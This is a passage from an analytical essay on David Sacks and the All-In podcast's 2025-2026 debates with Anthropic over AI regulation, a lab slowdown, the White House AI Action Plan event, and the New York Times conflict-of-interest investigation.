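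Sacks returned to the subject on 3 July to discuss the export controls that the government had applied to Anthropic. The main topic that day was "AI sovereignty", the idea that a business should own its models, including their weights (the learned numbers that make a model work), and the computers that run them. StationLM's *AI Sovereignty Wars, Palantir-Nvidia Deal, SCOTUS Birthright Ruling, Newsom's CA Budget Lie* (2026) gives the reason that Anthropic and OpenAI are moving into their customers' lines of business, so a customer who shares private data may be training a competitor. The Fable affair offered another reason, because a business that ran its own model would not have lost it overnight, although in that case the threat to its independence came from the federal government rather than an AI company.

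### Baker, Amodei and the "DMV for AI"

By the end of July Anthropic and OpenAI had published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for AI development to slow down. The hosts debated whether the companies meant it or were attempting regulatory capture, according to StationLM's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026). The charge of capture is less plausible for a slowdown than for a licensing requirement, because a limit on the most advanced models falls first on the companies that make them and gives their competitors time to catch up. A slowdown could still protect the leaders if it also stopped competitors from catching up, so its effect would depend largely on the wording of the rule, which a letter does not settle.

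The investor Gavin Baker was the guest on All-In's episode dated 15 August, in which the hosts debated whether AI was a threat comparable to nuclear weapons. That weekend Amodei replied on X, where he rarely posts, to Baker's criticism. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei defended both Anthropic's approach to regulation and the way it talks about risk. According to Summify's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic had failed to deliver on promises, but denied that he was disproportionately negative about AI or sought regulatory capture.

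The hosts answered Amodei on 21 August, with Sacks leading the discussion. According to Shortform's summary, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), Sacks argued that the proposed rules would benefit established firms, stifle innovation and perhaps give China the lead. He called what Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", after the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans queue for driving licences.

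Summify also describes the proposal as "FINRA-style". The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority is a private organisation, funded by its members, that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects firms and fines them under the supervision of a federal agency. It is a form of industry self-regulation, which the hosts had said in June that they preferred. All-In lists self-regulatory organisations among the topics of the August episode, along with Friedberg on safety and transparency and Palihapitiya's doubts about the "AI doom narrative". The two sides were therefore closer than the joke suggests. They still differed on whether membership should be compulsory and whether a government agency should back the rules.

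Sacks's worry about capture applies to a self-regulatory body, because its largest members tend to have the most influence over its rules. In AI those would be Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But this is an objection to self-regulation in general, and if he rejects self-regulation because of it, he is left with either government regulation or none.

Kahn responds to the joke by pointing out that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is the obvious case, but two companies build nearly all the world's large passenger jets, and Sacks could say this is the outcome he fears. A regulated industry can thrive and still may not give much of a chance to the dropout in a garage, whom Sacks worried about in 2023.

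The hosts also blamed AI doomers for a "datacenter panic", but polling suggests that concern about electricity bills is a likelier cause. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Fortune (2026), 64% of respondents said it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. Sacks seemed to recognise this concern in the spring, when he praised Trump for proposing that AI companies build their own power generation.

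### Coxon's resignation and the September episode

On 8 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models at Anthropic, had quit because he feared AI could slip out of control. Nolan (2026) quoted his accusation against AI companies in her headline, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, thought AI could kill everyone by 2030.

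As well as warning about danger, Coxon objects in Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), that Anthropic and its competitors are not acting responsibly. According to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), his core complaint is that the industry understands the risks and is going ahead anyway. This is nearly the reverse of Sacks's view that Anthropic talks about danger too much, since Coxon thought the company did not act on what it said.

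The warning spread quickly through Washington. Basu reports that the hosts spent much of their next episode, released on about 11 September, portraying the backlash as an orchestrated "doomer" campaign. He attributes the argument to the hosts together without saying which of them made it, so it can't be attributed to Sacks in particular. The argument extends Sacks's 2025 claim about a funded network, this time to explain a single event.

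Outside the show, a commentary in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, made the same case. It declared, "This was an op — there's no question about it," and began its account with the *Journal*'s exclusive. An exclusive does show some planning, since somebody has to talk to the newspaper before the story runs. But people who resign in protest usually want the protest to be heard, and Coxon could have arranged the story himself with one telephone call. To show a campaign, the hosts would need evidence that organised groups had worked with him beforehand or paid for the reaction afterwards. Even that evidence would not show that his warning was wrong. The Daily Wire's writer accepts this, and says the concerns "still should be taken seriously" whatever the motives of the people raising them.

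Fortune instead attributes the reaction to a change in the public. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very powerful AI, left the company in May 2024, hardly anyone was tracking opposition to data centres, and much of the public saw the turmoil as an internal company matter. Three polling operations found that opinion on data centres shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. The researcher Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic as this was happening. By September, Coxon had an audience that the others had lacked.

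This explanation is more persuasive than the campaign theory because it accounts for why one resignation caused an uproar when earlier ones had not. Its weakness is that opposition to data centres is largely about electricity rather than fear of extinction. Both explanations could also be true, since a campaign would have done better with a receptive public. The hosts may have been right that some people organised to spread Coxon's warning but wrong about why it worked.

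Forlini (2026) makes a better criticism of Coxon in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complaining that Coxon never says what anyone is supposed to do about the danger. A warning without a remedy can be correct, but a government cannot do much with it.

### Can a lab slow itself down?

Amodei's proposed remedy was to slow down all frontier AI development. Sacks replied that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026) reported this argument approvingly on 14 September in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, but did not connect it to the podcast.

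It is his sharpest argument of the year, because it is strange for a company to keep building a model that it believes might help end the world while asking someone else to make the company stop. Stopping is also possible. In August OpenAI gave details of a two-week pause in training that followed the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

The counterargument is that a company slowing down alone loses ground to its rivals. Even if two labs would both rather slow down together than race each other, each may do better by racing whatever the other does. Racing wins the market if the other lab slows and avoids losing it if the other lab races, so both race. Dropping out does not make a lab safe either, because a catastrophe caused by its rival's model would also reach its own staff. On this account, the labs lack assurance that their rivals will slow down too, and a government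 can provide it by binding all of them at once. They may even literally need permission, since American antitrust law is hostile to competitors who agree to hold back production.

Sacks cannot easily reject this reasoning, because he uses it himself. He opposes slowing American AI, arguing that China would not slow down too, and he had warned that ninety days was an eternity. If that is true for the United States, it is also true for Anthropic, whose nearest competitors are much closer to it than China's labs are to America's.

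He could reply that a law binding every American lab would only move the same problem to the level of countries, where solving it would take an international agreement, the "global AI governance" he attacked in 2025. So anyone who uses the two-lab argument for a national slowdown should also say what they would do about China. But this reply is a different argument from the claim that the labs could stop whenever they liked.

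### Who comes on the show

Amodei and Sacks have argued with each other for more than a year, but the August exchange was not face to face. Baker spoke on the podcast, Amodei answered with an essay on X, and the hosts responded to the essay on the podcast a week later. Amodei did not appear on that episode, although All-In's description of it begins "Join us as Dario Amodei responds to Gavin Baker".

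The named guests in this year's episodes on Anthropic were Gerstner, Baker and Bill Gurley, who joined for the encyclical. All three are investors, as is Ben Horowitz, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, who appeared with Sacks, Calacanis and Palihapitiya on 17 October. None of these episodes is known to have included Amodei, Coxon or any researcher who worries about extinction, though a debate with Sacks would have mattered most in these disputes. Such a person may have debated him elsewhere on the show, which has released nearly 300 numbered episodes and many separate interviews.

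Investors can be reasonable critics of Anthropic, but they ask an investor's questions. *AI泡沫破了吗？* ("Has the AI bubble burst?"), by 鲍, describes the October conversation about debt, computing supply and Anthropic's coming sale of shares. Calacanis put the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Palihapitiya advised it to accept a valuation of $1 trillion, half of what it was seeking, and raise at least $250 billion while it could. Horowitz said he was not at all worried about demand for the shares. If he is right, Anthropic hardly needs to frighten people to raise money, which was how Palihapitiya explained its warnings in 2025.

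## Two live events: Washington in July 2025 and Los Angeles in September 2026

President Trump has twice used All-In's live events to talk about AI. On 23 July 2025 he gave a speech and signed three executive orders at "Winning the AI Race", a one-day event in Washington. On 14 September 2026 he phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles.

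### The day in Washington

All-In hosted the Washington event with the Hill and Valley Forum, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) describes an audience of several hundred people and a stage setting of plush white chairs, American flags, patriotic music and videos of giant data centres. The four hosts shared the stage with three of the forum's founders. Of these seven people, Sacks worked for the administration and Jacob Helberg, one of the founders, was Trump's nominee for a senior State Department job.

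They went through the AI Action Plan, which the White House released that day. Vice President JD Vance, a former venture capitalist, got a standing ovation and said, "If we regulate ourselves to death we should blame our own leaders." The other guests included Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, Huang, and Lisa Su, who runs the rival chipmaker AMD and called the plan "an excellent blueprint". Sacks began the day by calling the consequences of losing the AI race "unthinkable".

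Friedberg had ten days to organise the July event. It was named after winning the race between countries, which he had told Sacks in May was a false story. He may not have changed his mind, because his own aim was different. In the recap episode a week later, All-In's *Trump AI Speech & Action Plan, DC Summit Recap, Hot GDP Print*, he said he had wanted to dispel the "myth that AI is just here to destroy jobs". He therefore chose speakers from chips, mining, energy and data centres, and on stage he accused the media of ignoring "immense job creation". Those industries do need workers, but a construction boom would not do much for the junior office workers whose job losses Amodei had forecast.

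### What the plan and the orders provide

Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and former Andreessen Horowitz investor, spent six months producing the plan, according to Goldman. It is 28 pages long and has more than 90 recommendations.

On state laws, the plan was milder than the moratorium the Senate had rejected three weeks earlier. It told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when handing out AI-related money, and to give less where the rules might make the money less effective. It also said Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws" that did not unduly restrict innovation. None of the three orders dealt with state laws. Trump went further in his speech and asked for one federal standard to override the states. The threat to states' funding in his December 2025 order came from the plan.

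On exports, the plan recommended selling American technology to approved countries while limiting China's access. One of the orders told the Commerce Department to set up a programme for "full-stack" packages, in which companies jointly offer a foreign buyer everything from chips to finished applications. This made Sacks's idea of winning, a world that runs on American technology, government policy. The strategic case for it is that a country that builds its data centres on American chips has less reason to buy Chinese ones. The policy was also very good for Nvidia, whose chief executive had rearranged his schedule to attend the event.

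A second order sped up permits for data centres. The third, on "woke" AI, allowed federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If a model failed to meet them, its supplier could have to pay for its removal.

The plan also recommended research into how models reach their outputs and how to control them, and government testing of frontier models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The hosts seldom mention these recommendations when they attack AI doomers. Sacks touched on this side of the plan in the recap, when he said that parts of Trump's speech had received too little attention. He said the government would try to stop malicious actors from misusing or stealing the technology and would monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". This is fairly close to what Anthropic says it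 wants, though the plan did not oblige any company to submit a model for testing.

### The hosts look back

Sacks compared the speech to John F. Kennedy's declaration of a space race and predicted that the comparison would dominate AI policy for years. In May, however, he had conceded to Friedberg that the AI race has no finish line, which fits poorly with the comparison. Kennedy's race had an obvious finish line, the Moon landing, after which the United States could cut its spending. A government that takes the comparison seriously should be able to say at what point it will have won the AI race.

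Sacks's favourite part of the day was the order on woke AI, which surprised Calacanis because it was the one people had mocked. Sacks answered that biased AI would be worse than social media censorship, since people usually find out when a website has removed a post but would not notice a model "rewriting history in real time".

Friedberg then questioned Sacks more closely than anyone else did in the episode. He asked whether private companies could still build whatever AI they liked. Sacks said they could, and that the order covered only what the government bought with taxpayers' money. Friedberg asked whether biased models were still a widespread problem. Sacks said they had been "a much bigger concern six months ago" and that the problem seemed to be going away by itself, but he wanted to make sure it did not return. Friedberg then asked whether Sacks would make neutrality a legal requirement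 for everyone, and Sacks said no.

These were good answers on free speech, but Sacks also called the order "a little bit of a shot across the bow" of Silicon Valley, which makes sense only if he expected the order to affect more than government purchases. It probably would, because training a separate model for federal customers is expensive and a company may prefer to change the one it sells to everybody. Somebody also has to decide what counts as neutral. Sacks said that accuracy can be measured, which is true of George Washington's race but not of most questions on which people accuse a model of bias. In 2023 he had opposed an AI agency, arguing that officials without an accepted test would favour the politically connected, and the same worry applies to officials who judge neutrality.

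He was less careful about Biden's order on AI, which he said had "required that DEI be inserted into all these models", public and private. The order told agencies to guard against discrimination when AI was used in areas such as housing and hiring, but it did not require developers to build any set of values into their models.

The hosts disagreed most about Calacanis's manners. He had pressed Vance on immigration, including visas for skilled foreign workers, and had argued with Chris Wright, the energy secretary, over solar power. Friedberg called his treatment of Wright "rough and inappropriate". Sacks, who had gone to the White House for part of the event, said that when he came back everyone was asking whether he had seen Calacanis "being a jerk to Chris Wright". Calacanis replied, "He's a civil servant. He has to answer hard questions." Sacks then admitted that Wright's chief of staff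 had told him Wright loved the exchange.

Calacanis was right about this, and he made his case in front of an audience he estimated to be 90% Republican. His argument with Wright also mattered for AI because data centres need a lot of electricity. He said that solar panels with batteries cost less than a new coal plant. Friedberg answered that natural gas was cheaper and faster than solar, which may be true but doesn't address his comparison with coal. Still, the two clashes the hosts remembered were over immigration and energy, and nobody recalled a hard question about whether AI might be dangerous.

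Palihapitiya said he had come away "really, really risk on", an investor's phrase for being ready to make riskier bets. He praised the speech, the orders and the new budget law for giving "those of us that are in these markets a ton of runway". Four months later, *The New York Times* asked who was profiting from policies like these.

### The New York Times investigation

The *Times* published its investigation on 30 November 2025, after five reporters had spent months on it. It alleged that Sacks had helped write the government's AI policy while remaining a major technology investor, that he had given technology executives access to the White House, and that policies he supported could bring Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales. The newspaper counted 708 technology investments that he still held, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also complained that his ethics filings omitted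 the value of his remaining stakes in AI and crypto companies and the dates on which he sold others.

In its investigation, the *Times* reported that All-In had prepared a proposal for the Washington event asking sponsors for $1 million in return for access to a private reception and other events at a summit with Trump. It also reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had stepped in to prevent All-In from being the sole host. A week after the event, Sacks was still calling it "the all in summit that we just hosted".

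Sacks said the article came from a search for a scandal. "Every time we would prove an accusation false, NYT pivoted to the next allegation," he wrote, as quoted in TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'*. He published a four-page letter in which his lawyers said the *Times* had misunderstood his status as a special government employee, which Congress designed to bring in experts from business. They said selling investments had cost him money, and that he had given up any podcast revenue tied to AI or crypto companies. The *Times* had dropped a reference to a dinner between Sacks and Huang that never took place. The lawyers also accused the newspaper of playing down similar or worse conflicts among Democratic advisers, naming Anita Dunn and Huma Abedin.

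The reply about the Washington event was that All-In had lost money hosting it and that nobody had sold access to the president. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, said that Sacks had dealt with potential conflicts before he started, and called his experience "an invaluable asset" for Trump's agenda.

The count of 449 companies may be less serious than it sounds. By late 2025 almost any software start-up could claim a tie to AI, and a tiny stake counts the same as a huge one. But without the values of the stakes, Sacks's defenders cannot show that they were small, and his losses on the investments he sold are not evidence about those he kept. His defenders can cite his compliance with the ethics rules against the charge that he broke them, but the broader complaint is that the rules let an investor write policy for an industry in which he invests.

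The loss on the event is a weaker defence than the denial that anyone sold access. A company can lose money on an event that makes it better known, and All-In could not have known the final cost when sponsors were approached. But the proposal does not prove that anyone sold access. If the *Times* was right about Wiles, the White House itself saw a problem with the arrangement and acted on it before the event. The investigation also concentrated on Sacks because he held the government job. His co-hosts had no such job in July 2025, so Palihapitiya could question cabinet members about markets he invested in and then say on air how much their answers had encouraged him.

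### Trump's call to Huang

The All-In Summit in September 2026 came at a worse time for the hosts' side of the argument. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic the week before, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk then endorsed it. Technology shares fell on 14 September, and Nvidia lost 3.4%, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

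Trump rang halfway through Huang's interview that morning. Kobie (2026) reports in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* that Huang put the president on speakerphone and told him he was "speaking with the world". Trump joked that Huang could design the most complex chip in the world but "can't figure out how to put you on speaker". He then dismissed the warnings about AI, saying "The robots will not be taking over" and, a moment later, "The whole thing is a hoax."

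Trump said that opposition to AI suited people who did not want America to succeed, who could be "political people" or China. *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir." Trump also criticised states that refuse permits for data centres, which he called "the oil of the next 20, 25 years". Huang promised him that every industry, company and state would win in the AI race. The crowd applauded, and Basu calls its reception of Trump "raucous".

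"Hoax" is a stronger charge than Sacks usually makes, because it implies that someone knows the story is false. In May 2025 Sacks had said that people at Anthropic believed their warnings, and that he saw some risk of a superintelligence beyond human control. Trump's suggestion about China is also hard to reconcile with that week's events, since the people asking for a slowdown ran American AI companies. Kobie mentions a rival theory among sceptics, that the alarm is meant to hold back challengers such as China. Both theories cast doubt on the labs' motives, but they differ on whom a slowdown would help.

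Huang was more careful when he spoke for himself. He said Coxon had shown "great courage" and that organisations should take whistleblowers seriously. He rejected predictions of the end of the world as "not grounded in science", but advised any AI company that feels "out of control" to pause or slow down. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) calls this "a more nuanced tone than Trump". The difference is also one of substance, because Huang's praise for Coxon's courage and his advice to pause make sense only if the problem is real and not a hoax.

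Huang was right that nobody has a scientific method for calculating the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2030. For the same reason, nobody can show that the chance is negligible. He also said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. The two are often compatible, because customers want reliable products. But testing takes time, and a company that finds something alarming just before a release does have to choose between speed and safety.

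He had a financial interest in the answer, since a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. The week before, he had suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity was good for the security business: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem." The same reasoning would discount his own reassurance, so it is better to judge both sides by their arguments. Sceptics had also suggested that the warnings were meant to boost Anthropic before it sold shares to the public. The fall in technology shares counts against that theory, because talk of a slowdown had just made investors less keen on AI companies.

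### Sacks and the summit

Sacks was one of the summit's hosts, but Scribner and The Straits Times quote nothing he said on stage, and his known remarks on AI risk from those days come from elsewhere. The day before the call, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had advised the two labs to slow down if they wished and stop asking for anything in return. He wanted AI companies disciplined by product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause, rather than by a system of government approval.

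Huang's advice to companies that feel out of control was therefore close to Sacks's. Both men left the decision to the companies, though Sacks at least added the penalty of legal liability. Liability has an advantage over licensing because it does not require officials to know in advance which models are dangerous. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent the largest disasters. Sacks's position on the states also complicates his remedy. American product liability is mostly state law, so a federal standard that overrode state rules on AI would have to leave that law in place for his remedy to work.

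### Speakers, questioners and absentees

The organisers chose the speakers in Washington, and Friedberg said they had turned away many technology executives who wanted to speak. Cabinet members who asked to join got places, though Friedberg had to move even the Treasury secretary off the stage after his 20 minutes. The guests Goldman names were officials, chipmakers, the head of a mining company and the creator of Gmail. None of them ran a leading AI lab or was known for warning about AI. Anthropic would not have come simply to attack the plan, since the response it published that day welcomed many of the recommendations while asking for stricter export controls and for rules on what developers must disclose. It would have been useful to ask Sacks about either request.

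The two people reporters quoted on AI risk in Los Angeles were Huang, who sells chips to the labs, and Trump, who was not in the room. It is unclear whether the head of any lab discussed the subject in another session. Coxon's warning and Amodei's essay came up, but neither man was there to defend them. The audience's applause is poor evidence of what Americans think about AI, because All-In (2026) selects attendees through a "competitive application process" and promises speakers "a hand-selected audience".

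After the Washington event, Calacanis told Sacks that officials worked for the public and were "all gonna take our questions" at the next summit. He kept to that principle with Vance and Wright. In the reported part of the 2026 call, nobody asked Trump who was behind the hoax, or why Altman and Musk had joined it. A surprise call is a bad time to cross-examine a president, and Trump had called Huang, not the hosts. Still, he made a much bolder claim than his vice president and energy secretary had the year before, and he faced less questioning about it.

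The White House spokesman Kush Desai told Basu that Trump "has always listened to a variety of opinions" from experts. Trump may well do so in private, and his officials took Anthropic's Mythos seriously enough to consider a review. In public, the sides are becoming more entrenched. Sacks has given his blessing to a campaign of more than $100 million for the 2026 midterm elections, which supports Trump's AI agenda and aims to punish candidates who want tougher regulation. Basu reports a fear inside the labs that people will start to hear any warning about catastrophic risk as opposition to Trump.
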